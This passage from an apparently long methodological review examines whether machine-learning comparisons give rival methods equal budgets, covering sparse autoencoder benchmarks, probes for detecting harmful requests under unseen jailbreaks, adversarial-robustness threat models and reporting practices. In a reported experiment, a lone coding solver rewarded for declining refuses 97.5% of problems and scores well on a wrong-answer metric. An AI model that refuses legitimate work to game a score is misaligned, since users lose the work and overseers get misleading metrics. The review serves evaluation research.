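| MP-SAE | 0.82 | 0.49 | 1,151 million | 4,832 million |
| ConSDL | 0.84 | 0.78 | 1,397 million | 1,302 million |

ConSDL was the most consistent, but it used about 12 times as much compute as a standard SAE in training and 69 times as much in use. MP-SAE, which selects features one at a time, also needs a lot of compute but had the lowest consistency of strengths in the table, so heavy computation alone doesn't make an SAE consistent. The experiments don't show how much better a standard or TopK SAE would do with 12 times its training budget.

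The tuning also favoured ConSDL over TopK. For ConSDL and the standard SAE, Choi and colleagues tried several penalties, kept those that gave an L0 within 15% of the target, and chose the one with the highest product of direction consistency and the share of usable features. For TopK, they set k to the target. ConSDL could thus benefit from having its penalty chosen partly on the score used to judge it.

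Selection probably had a modest effect, because in one set-up several ConSDL settings beat the strongest rival on both kinds of consistency. Averaged over the models, ConSDL led the best rival by 13.3% on consistency of strengths but only 1.9% on consistency of directions, and selection could matter for a lead that small. On tests of whether one or a few features could identify a concept, ConSDL was usually close to the best SAEs but not clearly ahead.

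### SAEBench

Researchers who match SAEs on L0 must still choose which score to compare. SAEBench evaluates more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with dictionaries of about 4,000 to 65,000 features and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. It uses eight measures, including reconstruction, how well a single feature identifies a concept, and whether changing some features alters one fact without disturbing related ones.

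The Matryoshka SAE, which trains the first part of its dictionary to reconstruct the activations without the rest, was the strongest design overall. At L0 values from 40 to 200, it led on five of the eight measures. Some other designs reconstructed the activations better, so ranking the designs at equal L0 by reconstruction alone would have put a different one first.

One of the five measures tests for feature absorption, a fault that the pressure for sparsity can cause. Every pig is a mammal, so a dictionary with separate features for "pig" and "mammal" needs both to describe a pig. An SAE can use one fewer active feature by learning "pig" and "mammal except pig" instead. The second feature looks like a mammal detector but fails on pigs. Using fewer active features lowers L0 without making the reconstruction worse, so the fault makes an SAE look better on a plot of reconstruction against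 L0.

Matryoshka's lead on five measures is less secure than it sounds. Shi and colleagues report that Chanin, in a 2026 audit, recommends against using two of them. On synthetic data, one of the two ranked a dictionary of correct features below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries. The audit also found that one score could vary by 23% between repeated measurements of the same SAE. Matryoshka still leads on absorption, which the audit didn't test, and on changing one fact without disturbing others.

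Karvonen and colleagues advise developers of new methods to train several SAEs with L0 values from 20 to 200, and to train directly comparable baselines. Many of their measures depend strongly on sparsity, so an apparent improvement at one L0 may come from sparsity alone. All of these comparisons are mainly between SAEs, so whether SAEs are more useful than simpler methods is a separate question.

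### Is there a right L0?

Some researchers object that a comparison at equal L0 can be unfair. According to Shi and colleagues, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an SAE with too low an L0 merges features that tend to occur together, while one with too high an L0 can learn meaningless mixtures. If the chosen L0 is wrong for both designs, the comparison shows only which performs better at a bad setting. If it suits only one design, the ranking could reverse at another value.

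In Bal's toy model, each of the 32 true features is present 5% of the time, so on average 1.6 are present at once. Every SAE in the table had an L0 of at least 4, so the table can't show whether precision would fall if L0 became too low. Comparing the two designs at an L0 of 13 matches their sparsity, but both then use about eight times as many features as are present. The lack of a difference in precision at that L0 is therefore weak evidence that the two designs are equally good at finding features.

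Nobody knows how many true features are active in a real language model, and there may be no single best L0 even when the true features are known. In Chanin's audit, on synthetic data, feature directions were most accurate at one L0 and the timing of their activation was most accurate at another. The common L0 of 219 in the Othello study is the average of eight different best values, so it may not be the best for any of the designs.

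How to treat L0 depends on what the SAE is for. If a person has to read through the active features, a higher L0 means more work, so every method should have the same upper limit on L0. As with N in best-of-N, a method should be free to use a lower value if that works better. If the aim is to find the model's true features, L0 is more like a learning rate, and each method should use its own best value, chosen with the same number of trials and on data separate from the final test.

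Plotting performance against L0, treated as the budget, lets readers with a fixed limit compare the curves up to that point and lets others compare the peaks. The Gated SAE's reconstruction curve was better throughout the tested range, so no choice of L0 within that range could have reversed the ranking.

Curves take a lot of compute and don't remove every inequality. Seven designs at three widths and six sparsity levels would need 126 SAEs for a single language model. Comparing peaks also favours a design tested at more L0 values, since each value is another tuning trial. Some designs can't cover the whole L0 range. In the Othello study, one design's L0 never exceeded about 183 at any setting in its grid, so it couldn't be compared with the others above that level.

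## Do sparse autoencoders beat simple baselines given the same data and effort?

SAEs are worth training only if they do something that simpler methods can't do as well. Researchers have promoted them for detecting a concept in a model's activations, steering a model towards a concept, and finding features that nobody had thought to look for. The usual baseline for detection is a linear probe, a classifier trained on labelled examples to predict whether the concept is present from a weighted sum of the activations. For steering, the baselines are prompting and fine-tuning. Discovery has no obvious baseline, so researchers compare a trained SAE with one whose features are partly random.

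Probes and SAEs use different budgets. A probe needs labelled examples of every concept but very little compute. An SAE trains without labels on hundreds of millions of tokens, and then someone must identify which of its features, if any, corresponds to the concept.

### SAE probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE probes with simple baselines on 113 yes-or-no detection tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page. They ran each text through Gemma 2 9B, took the activations at the last token and trained classifiers on up to 1,024 labelled examples. Each SAE probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. The baselines were logistic regression on the raw activations and four other standard classifiers. They tried ten hyperparameter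 settings for every method. They scored each classifier by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The main measure was how much SAE probes add to the baselines:

gain = test AUC of the best method, SAE probes included − test AUC of the best baseline,

where "best" means the highest AUC on validation data. Kantamneni and colleagues had many SAEs to choose from, so choosing on test scores would have favoured SAEs. The measure also fits the decision of someone who already has good classifiers and wonders whether to add an SAE.

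With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but using it on those tasks slightly lowered the average test score.

Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions, where a few interpretable features might be more robust. They varied the number of examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and found no meaningful gain at any value. They also flipped up to half of the training labels and, on eight tasks, altered the test data. Validation scores are unreliable in those conditions, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe did worse on average. One SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC was only 0.64 when the test texts were in French.

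Every method had the same labelled data and the same number of settings. The baselines included five kinds of classifier and the SAE probes only one, but SAE probes also trailed plain logistic regression on average, so this difference doesn't explain the result. Two smaller inequalities had opposite effects. SAEs were chosen partly by their test scores, which favoured them, but adding several SAE probes put them at a disadvantage by giving more chances to pick one that had been lucky on the validation data.

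An earlier study by Bricken and colleagues had found a slight advantage for SAE probes that used every token of a text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on about 60 of their datasets, and the result depended on whether the baselines could use every token too:

| SAE probes use | Baselines use | Datasets on which SAE probes win |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| All tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
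| Either | Either | 8.7% |

More than half of the apparent improvement in the second row came from giving only the SAE probes the whole text. Bricken and colleagues had used max-pooling, which takes the highest value across tokens. This suits SAE features but works poorly on raw activations, so a fair baseline needed a method that learns which tokens matter.

This baseline took additional effort, which few papers would report. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the team tried hard to find a strong baseline, and that the team "really wanted SAEs to win". A team that stopped at the second row of the table could have published a positive result in good faith.

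### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results on a task closer to practical safety work. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts to detect whether a user wanted something harmful, then tested them on different datasets with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. A jailbreak is text added to a request to get past a model's safety training.

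A linear probe scored an AUC of about 0.999 on the new data. Single SAE features did much worse. A probe on about 20 features fitted the training data but was distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Part of the problem was that the SAEs lost information. Even a linear probe did worse on the SAE's reconstruction than on the original activations, by 0.048 on the new data with the original SAEs.

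The team put the extra effort in this study into the SAEs, which they retrained and fine-tuned in several ways. Rajamanoharan had also helped to invent the Gated SAE, so a bias against SAEs is unlikely. The comparison is still limited because the linear probe was nearly perfect, so an SAE could at best have tied with it. The probe also benefited from an SAE. Using the SAE's features, the team found that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. They then removed such giveaways from the data, and the linear probe might have generalised less well if they hadn't.

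Smith and colleagues lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research, citing this result and several negative ones from other groups. They still expect SAEs to be useful in some situations. Their study shares two authors with Kantamneni and colleagues' study, so the two are not fully independent.

### Detection and steering in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared detection and steering methods on 500 concepts in two sizes of Gemma 2. The concepts came from published descriptions of SAE features, so each concept had a matching feature, at least according to the feature's description. A language model wrote the training examples, 144 per concept including the negative ones.

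To steer with an SAE, they added a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model wrote. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The harmonic mean of the three ratings is low if any one is low. A dash in the table means the method doesn't apply.

| Method | Labelled examples used | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
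|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | None | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Positive half | – | 0.615 |
| Difference between class averages | All 144 | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | All 144 | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE, feature chosen with examples | All 144 | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE, feature chosen by description | None | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Labelled data accounts for about nine-tenths of the gap in detection between the SAE and the linear probe. The SAE trailed the probe by 0.245 when its feature was chosen from the published descriptions, but by only 0.023 when it was chosen using the same 144 labelled examples. The remaining tenth may reflect the limits of using a single feature. The test was also fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, almost as much as the SAE with examples.

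Steering gave a different ranking. The linear probe, one of the best detectors, scored lower than the SAE, and choosing the SAE feature with labelled examples did not help. Prompting scored highest by a wide margin. Unequal tuning can't explain prompting's lead, because the SAE could use the best of 14 steering strengths for each concept, while prompting had no strength to tune. But prompting did benefit from work done outside the experiment, since another language model wrote the prompts and Gemma's developers had already trained the model to follow instructions. Someone who only wants a certain kind of answer can use both advantages, so prompting is the right baseline for that purpose, but the result is little evidence of how well the SAE's features describe the model.

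Wu and colleagues say that the weak SAE scores partly reflect poor feature descriptions. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested this by matching features to the tags that users had given posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They filtered out features that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches. The original SAE scores in AxBench had been below 0.2. On several forums, steering with the selected features scored close to LoRA's AxBench score of about 0.6 on the same model, though prompting was still better.

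This comparison was also unequal, because Jørgensen and Hansen selected the best-matched features for the SAE but copied LoRA's score from AxBench, which tested it on other concepts. The new concepts were probably easier, because prompting scored higher on them too. Better tuning of the steering strength is a less likely reason for the improvement, because when Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random features and their published descriptions, the scores were largely consistent with those in AxBench. The study therefore shows that some SAE features steer much better than the average in AxBench suggests, but it doesn't show that SAEs match fine-tuning.

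### SAEs with random parts

Some SAE scores might be high even if training had found no real features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this by fixing parts of an SAE at or near random values and training the rest normally. One version had a frozen decoder, so every feature's direction was random. Another had a frozen encoder, so random weights determined which inputs activated each feature most strongly. In the third, called soft-frozen, each feature's direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

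All versions had the same starting values, hyperparameters and 500 million tokens of training data. The table shows results for one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B with an L0 of 160, averaged over three training runs. Explained variance measures reconstruction, probing measures how accurately the single best feature identifies a concept, and editing measures whether changing features alters one fact but not others.

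| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random baselines match trained SAEs, citing baseline scores of 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing, against 0.72 on each for the trained SAE. The 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline did that well on both. Taking the best baseline for each measure gives the baselines extra trials. Across all their models and designs, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing, and in all 30 on reconstruction.

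The soft-frozen version is also less random than its name suggests, because its constraint leaves room for a lot of learning. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to another, learned direction, whereas two random directions in this model would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Scores stayed surprisingly high under a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a learned similarity of up to about 0.3. Editing fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and probing from 0.66 to 0.64.

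Chance explains the probing result, since a few of 73,728 features are likely to correlate with almost any concept. A convincing description of a feature is also weak evidence that training discovered it, because predictions based on descriptions were right 88% of the time for soft-frozen features and 90% for trained ones.

### How reliable are the tests?

A near tie between trained and random features could also mean that the tests are too crude to distinguish them. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the SAEBench tests five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. On the standard single-feature probing test, scores from two single runs had to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The fully trained SAE beat the frozen decoder by 0.03. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three training runs, which reduces the noise, but a gap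 of that size is still weak evidence of a real difference. The trained SAE's deficit of 0.01 on editing is even weaker evidence, since its score varied by about 0.05 between training runs.

The most reliable test Chanin examined was a version of the probing test built on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues. A score difference of only 0.004 was enough to distinguish two SAEs, but similar SAEs were hard to separate even with this test. When Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE three times each, only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Chanin advises against two tests that remove features and measure the effect on classifiers. These tests could give an SAE lower scores the longer it trained.

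The comparisons with linear probes are less vulnerable to this problem, because Kantamneni and colleagues averaged over many datasets and the gaps in AxBench were often much larger than the noise.

### Training data and training cost

More training data seems unlikely to help SAEs catch up with linear probes. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs of four designs on 5, 25, 50 and 500 million tokens, keeping the other settings fixed. Single-feature probing was about equally accurate at every budget, and smaller budgets sometimes did better. This evidence is indirect, because the study compared SAEs only with one another and stopped at 500 million tokens.

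None of the comparisons with probes or prompting counted the cost of training the SAE. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 GPU for each SAE, which would cost $24 at $2 an hour. Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 for each generated example. At that price, 144 examples for one concept cost less than a cent, and $24 would buy examples for about 2,800 concepts. On these figures, training a new SAE saves money only for someone who needs thousands of concepts, and its features still need descriptions. There is no training cost if a team can download an existing SAE, and a probe may cost far more if it needs human labels. Counting the training cost would therefore make SAEs look worse in most of these experiments, but not for every user.

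### Discovery without labels

Defenders of SAEs reply that these comparisons don't test the main purpose of SAEs, which is to find concepts that nobody has thought to look for. If a model had an unexpected goal, researchers would have no labelled examples with which to train a probe, but an SAE would give them a list of features to inspect. On this view, the hardest part is identifying the concept and getting labelled examples of it, and the comparisons provide both to the probe in advance.

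Some of the best evidence for this reply comes from the critics. Smith and colleagues noticed the difference in questions between their datasets because a feature for question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts. They doubt they would have found it with only linear probes unless they had read through the data. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature that responded to ungrammatical sentences and often disagreed with the labels of a well-known grammar dataset. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences and judged 25% of the labels to be wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the single feature was much more accurate than logistic regression, which had learned from the faulty labels.

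Kantamneni and colleagues later showed that logistic regression could also find the labelling errors. In another dataset, an SAE feature had shown that texts by ChatGPT tended to end in a full stop and human texts in a space. They reached the same conclusion with logistic regression by running it over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it responded most. But in both cases they already knew from the SAE what there was to find. None of these studies ran a fair test, which would give two teams the same data and the same number of hours, give only one of them an SAE, and count what each discovered.

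These examples also don't show discovery without labels, because in each case the researchers started with two labelled groups of texts and looked for features that differed between them. They found a flaw in a dataset rather than an unexpected property of a model.

Experiments with known features suggest that SAEs may miss many of the rare features that a search for unexpected behavior needs to find. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 features, some common and some very rare, and trained SAEs with the correct dictionary size and L0. TopK recovered 43% of the features and three other designs recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

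More training data may help with discovery even though it does little for probing. Ghosh and colleagues checked how many of an SAE's features had a close match in an SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, the share rose from 2% with 5 million training tokens to 29% with 50 million. Even at 50 million, most of the features that a researcher might have reported as discoveries had no close match.

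## Is an unequal comparison ever the right one?

Researchers sometimes leave budgets unequal on purpose, as Fang and colleagues did when they kept each attack's published settings. Some argue that the budget needed for a successful attack is irrelevant, or that people choosing a product need to see each method at a realistic budget. Others argue that equal budgets are unfair because older methods have had years of tuning. Each argument holds only for some claims.

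### Breaking a defence and ranking two defences

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) argues that every defence needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Nobody can properly test a defence's claim without one. The claim is that no attack within the stated limits will succeed, so a single successful attack within those limits refutes it, whether the attack took an hour or a year to find.

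Athalye and colleagues give an example of a complete claim: a classifier is 90% accurate against an attacker who has full access and may change each pixel value by at most 0.031. The claim is false if someone finds permitted changes that fool the classifier on half of the test images. Because the claim sets no limit on compute, the defender can't object that the attack used too much.

The attack must stay within any limits the claim sets. Suppose a defence claims to resist changes to a CIFAR-10 photograph with a total size (Euclidean length) of up to 1.5. An attack that changes each of the photograph's 3,072 pixel values by up to 0.1 can reach a total size of about 5.5, so it would not break that claim, although Carlini and colleagues would still consider it useful research. Limits on compute also apply if the claim includes them. Tamirisa and colleagues assumed an attacker limited to about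 500 fine-tuning steps, so an attack that needs 5,000 would not refute their claim.

Ranking two defences is harder because an attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Suppose a custom attack lowers defence A's accuracy to 40%, while a standard attack lowers defence B's to 50%. B's true robust accuracy could be anything from 0% to 50%, so these figures don't show which defence is better. To rank the defences, evaluators need to put similar effort into attacking each one.

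Running the same attack on both defences does not ensure similar effort. Carlini and colleagues point out that researchers developed existing attacks and their default settings against existing defences, so these attacks may work badly on a new one. Equal effort would require equally skilled people to spend equal time adapting attacks to each defence, which nobody can measure exactly.

A mathematical guarantee can show which of two defences is better even if they weren't attacked with equal effort. If a proof shows that defence C keeps at least 45% accuracy, and an attack has reduced defence A's accuracy to 40%, C is better under that threat model, however much work went into the attack. But *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) says that such guarantees were still too weak to match the robustness of adversarial training.

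### Choosing a method to deploy

A company choosing between a trained model and best-of-16 needs to know the quality and cost of each as it would actually run them, not at equal compute. If one system scores 82 at a cent per answer and the other scores 80 at a tenth of a cent, the company can use that comparison to choose, even though it is unequal. The comparison would be misleading only if the report left out the costs.

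Which resource matters most depends on how the model will be used. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) contrasts a model built into a device, where speed matters most, with a recommendation system that a company retrains constantly, where training can be a major expense. The paper cites estimates from Nvidia and Amazon that running trained models made up 80% to 90% of the machine-learning workload. For many companies, then, matching training compute would equalize only the smaller part of the workload.

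*The Framework Tax* (2023) warns that FLOPs and parameter counts often fail to predict efficiency in practice. The time or money a method takes, measured on the intended hardware, is more useful to a buyer.

Even when a paper reports how much compute each method used, its conclusions about compute can be unjustified. Researchers often say that their method does almost as well as a rival with a fraction of the training compute. Dehghani and colleagues call this claim invalid if nobody has tuned the rival for a small budget. Their example is an image classifier trained on a short and a long schedule. With the short schedule, it learned much faster but ended at a lower accuracy. Stopping the long run early and using that score as the baseline would therefore underestimate what the classifier can do on a small budget.

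### Do equal budgets favour old methods?

An established method often comes with good default settings that the next researcher can use without further tuning. If a new method gets the same settings or the same few trials, it may perform worse only because nobody has yet learned how to tune it.

Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, suspected that their algorithm, KLQ, had this handicap. KLQ is an alternative to PPO that learns to predict the future reward of each possible next token and derives the model's probabilities from those predictions. They compared the two on summarising forum posts and replying in conversations, using models of about 1 billion parameters. Both algorithms used a popular software library's default settings, which earlier work had optimised for PPO.

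The two methods reached similar rewards in almost the same time. Both took 5 hours 16 minutes on summaries, and they finished within two minutes of each other on conversations. A judge model preferred KLQ's answers at every KL penalty tested, but it compared answers to only 32 prompts per task, so the individual win rates are imprecise. Brown and colleagues suggest that further tuning might improve KLQ significantly.

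The study's side experiments give little support for a large handicap to KLQ. The default learning rate was a good choice for both algorithms, and KLQ seemed, if anything, less sensitive to it. The setting λ, which controls how directly the final reward influences training on earlier tokens, was also close to its best value for KLQ. Most other settings remain untested. PPO did inherit one benefit from its code, a rescaling of its advantage estimates that has no obvious equivalent in KLQ. Similar rescaling greatly improved PPO in the programming experiments of Xu and colleagues. A handicap is therefore plausible, but the study doesn't demonstrate one, and PPO might also have improved with tuning for these tasks.

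Hardware can favour established methods too. Hooker argues in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that some research ideas win because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better. Most components of deep neural networks existed by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors handled the necessary matrix multiplications badly. Researchers widely accepted the approach only decades later, after they began using graphics processors built for video games. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics processors.

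So a comparison at equal running time in 1990 would have measured the computers as much as the ideas. Newer designs may now face a similar problem. Hooker cites capsule networks, an unusual kind of image classifier, which run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on chips optimised for matrix multiplication.

These examples show that an equal budget can hide a good idea, but they are a weak defence of any particular method that loses. Hooker acknowledges how hard it is to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, and the developers of any failed method could claim that theirs would have. A method's age is also a poor guide to which side an equal budget favours, because older methods aren't always better tuned. In the optimizer study by Wen and colleagues, the old method, AdamW, had the badly chosen learning rate. Mahadik and colleagues found that DPO's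 best settings on one dataset were its worst on another, so inherited settings can also be wrong for a new task.

### Three meanings of equal

Researchers who say that they treated methods equally may mean that every method had the same settings, that every method had the same search effort, or that every method ran at its best. These can produce different winners, as in this invented example with three methods:

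| Method | Same settings, taken from P | Best of 10 trials each | Best after a very long search |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | **70** | 71 | 72 |
| Q | 64 | **74** | 75 |
| R | 55 | 68 | **79** |

P wins with the shared settings because they were chosen for P. Q is easy to tune and wins when each method gets ten trials. R performs best when well tuned, but good settings for it are rare, so ten trials are not enough to find them. All three columns are accurate, and a researcher who printed only one could honestly call the comparison fair.

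Sharing settings is most useful for testing a single change to an algorithm. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) adds a new component to several reinforcement-learning algorithms. It keeps each algorithm's existing tuned settings with and without the component, and tunes only the component's own settings. This isolates the change fairly well. Two smaller inequalities remain, because the existing settings suit the version without the component and only the version with it benefits from the new tuning. Shared settings work less well for algorithms that differ more, as the results for SimPO in Li's OXRL study suggest.

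Equal search effort suits readers who can do about that much tuning themselves. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026) gave every method 30 trials with the same automatic tuner. The new method was at a disadvantage because it had two more settings to tune than the others. Lucic and colleagues accept this kind of disadvantage as fair because users face it too, but it still makes the comparison a less fair test of the method's potential.

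To compare methods at their best, Melis and colleagues and Wen and colleagues ended each search when results stopped improving. That rule can fail, because there is no way to prove that a search has found the best settings. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) ran up to 200 trials for each combination of algorithm and dataset. On tasks where actions are continuous quantities, such as how hard to push, most of the improvement came within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle, so a levelling score is not a reliable sign that the ranking is final. On tasks with a fixed list of actions, agreement with the final ranking rose quickly in the first 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept improving.

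### Why matching one budget can leave others unequal

If one method needs twice as much compute per training step as another, researchers can match the steps or the total compute, but not both.

Dehghani and colleagues illustrate a similar conflict with four versions of an image classifier that splits each picture into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens.

| Patch width | Parameters | FLOPs per image | Time per image |
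|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 86.5 million | 78.5 billion | 7.17 ms |
| 16 pixels | 86.6 million | 17.6 billion | 1.30 ms |
| 32 pixels | 88.2 million | 4.4 billion | 0.39 ms |
| 64 pixels | 95.3 million | 0.9 billion | 0.11 ms |

The version with the most parameters is also the fastest. A comparison at equal parameters would treat the first two versions as the same size, although the first needs 4.5 times as many FLOPs as the second and takes 5.5 times as long.

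Ranking models by FLOPs can also give a different result from ranking them by speed. Dehghani and colleagues compared a 48-layer classifier with one that had fewer but wider layers. The two had similar numbers of parameters and FLOPs, and the deeper one was more accurate, so it looked clearly better on both measures. The wider one was not necessarily worse when compared on speed, because the hardware could do more of its operations at the same time.

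Matching compute can weaken the baseline. In one study that Dehghani and colleagues criticise, researchers shrank the language model BERT until it used as many FLOPs as their new model, Perceiver IO. The shrunken BERT had 20 million parameters and 6 layers, while Perceiver IO had 425 million parameters and 40 layers. Dehghani and colleagues consider this BERT severely handicapped. When no single way of matching the models is fair, they advise reporting several.

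In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) matched training steps and disclosed that other resource use was unequal. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter coding model together, one as a solver and one as an auditor. The solver writes a program or declines to answer, and the auditor either writes a test meant to expose a bug or declines. After each round, a controller uses the pair's results on held-out problems to pick the next set of rewards from eight candidates.

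The main baseline trained the solver alone. Every run had 80 rounds of 150 steps, which the pair split evenly between solver and auditor. Agarwal and colleagues say the pair took more time and inference compute during training, because the auditor also had to write tests and the system had to run them. The table shows the share of each solver's samples in which it submitted a wrong program.

| Training | Wrong programs |
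|---|---|
| None | 61.9% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |
| Pair, fixed right-or-wrong rewards | 60.8% |
| Pair, fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Pair, controller chooses the rewards | 28.6% |

The auditor's extra compute is a poor explanation for the drop to 28.6%, since the two pairs with fixed rewards had an auditor too and barely improved. The solver in each pair was also trained for only 6,000 steps, half as many as the solver trained alone.

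The difference in rewards is a more serious problem for the comparison with the solver alone. That solver got no reward for declining or for a wrong program, so it had no reason to decline. All eight of the controller's reward sets gave the solver a reward for declining. Agarwal and colleagues also trained a lone solver with a small reward for declining, and it declined 97.5% of the time. It submitted wrong programs in only 1% of samples but correct ones in only 1.5%, so ranking by the share of wrong programs alone would put this nearly useless solver first.

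The study doesn't report testing a lone solver that loses points for wrong programs, or one with a controller to adjust its rewards. The controller's choice among eight reward sets is a form of tuning that the lone solver never received. With one training run per method, the study is reasonable evidence that changing the rewards helped the pair, but weaker evidence that a pair is better than a well-tuned lone solver.

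### A test for readers

To judge an unequal comparison, a reader can write down the exact claim and then identify which budget it requires to be equal.

| Claim | What must be equal |
|---|---|
| This attack breaks the defence | Nothing, but the attack must stay within the threat model |
| Defence A is harder to break than defence B | The compute for attacks and the effort spent adapting them |
| This new component improves the algorithm | Training compute, data and tuning |
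| Method A is better for a team with 30 trials | The number of trials and the compute per trial |
| Method A can reach a higher score than method B | The rule for ending the search |
| System A is better value for users | Nothing, but each score needs the cost that users will pay |

The same experiment can be a fair test of one claim but not of another. If Agarwal and colleagues claim that choosing rewards during training helps a solver–auditor pair, the pairs with fixed rewards are a suitable baseline, because they trained for the same number of steps and also trained an auditor. To show that a pair uses compute better than a lone solver, the experiment would need to give both the same total compute, and giving them the same number of steps does not do that.

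If the required budget is unequal, whether the result holds depends on which method had more of it. When the loser had more, as BoN did against CodeAttack, the result usually holds, unless the extra budget can hurt performance, as a large N can in best-of-N with a weak reward model. When the winner had more, the result depends on whether the loser could have benefited from the extra budget. The lone solver's accuracy on the held-out problems it attempted peaked after round 4 of 80 and then stayed roughly flat, so more steps with the same rewards would probably not have helped it.

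## What should a paper report so that readers can check the budgets?

Readers can judge an unequal comparison only if the paper gives the budgets, and many papers don't.

### How often papers report budgets

In August 2026, *The Illusion of Replacement* audited the 12 comparisons of specialized and general-purpose models that mattered most to its conclusions. Four of the 12 controlled or reported compute. Three of those four quantified the difference in compute, and each time this changed how the result should be read. In one, researchers removed the language model from three forecasting systems, and the systems did as well or better with up to a thousand times less computing time.

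In the same review, a single assessor rated 43 studies on whether their budgets were equal or at least reported. Only four passed, and 37 gave too little information for the assessor to tell. The studies covered tables, graphs, proteins and similar data, so the figures may not apply to safety research.

There seems to be no such count for safety papers. Many jailbreak evaluations keep each attack's original search settings, according to He and colleagues, who don't say what share do. *Position* (2026) audited ten interpretability papers, three of them on sparse autoencoders, but it examined the assumptions behind causal claims, not budgets. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field has no standard way to audit experiments. It describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found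 both partly right, but their methods differed too much for a direct comparison. For image classifiers, Pang and colleagues compared the training settings of 21 methods, but this doesn't show how many trials each team ran to find those settings.

Larger surveys of reporting exist for machine learning in general, but they mostly cover hardware. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, searched 13,921 papers from three leading language-processing conferences. The share that reported both the GPU model and the number of GPUs rose from about 15% in 2020 to 49% in 2025. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, found that only 16.5% of papers on large general-purpose models from 2022 to 2024 reported the number of GPUs. Their software found the number in 116 of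 312 papers, while human readers found it in 172, so the 16.5% figure is too low. If the software missed the same share in all the papers, the true figure would be about 24%.

Knowing the hardware isn't enough to work out a budget, since eight GPUs may have run for a day or a month. The stated number of GPUs can also be incomplete. Hao and colleagues asked first authors how many GPUs they had really used for 140 papers. The number was higher than the paper stated in 65 cases and lower in 21. The authors' comments suggest that some of the extra GPUs were used for experiments left out of the paper, which could include tuning trials.

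Papers have been especially poor at describing their tuning. For *Show Your Work*, Dodge and colleagues checked 50 papers from 2018. They found that 74% gave at least some of the best settings but only 8% gave the ranges searched, so readers usually couldn't tell how large the search had been.

Readers can sometimes estimate a missing budget. Dodge and colleagues ran random searches on published models and calculated how many trials it took, on average, to match the published score. BiDAF, a question-answering model, took 55 trials, or 18 days on one GPU. Matching the scores in another paper took about two trials for the simplest baseline and about 20 for the proposed model. With more trials, all the models in that paper improved on their published scores, and their ranking depended on the number of trials. These estimates are rough because they depend on the ranges searched and because an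 experienced researcher tuning by hand may need fewer trials.

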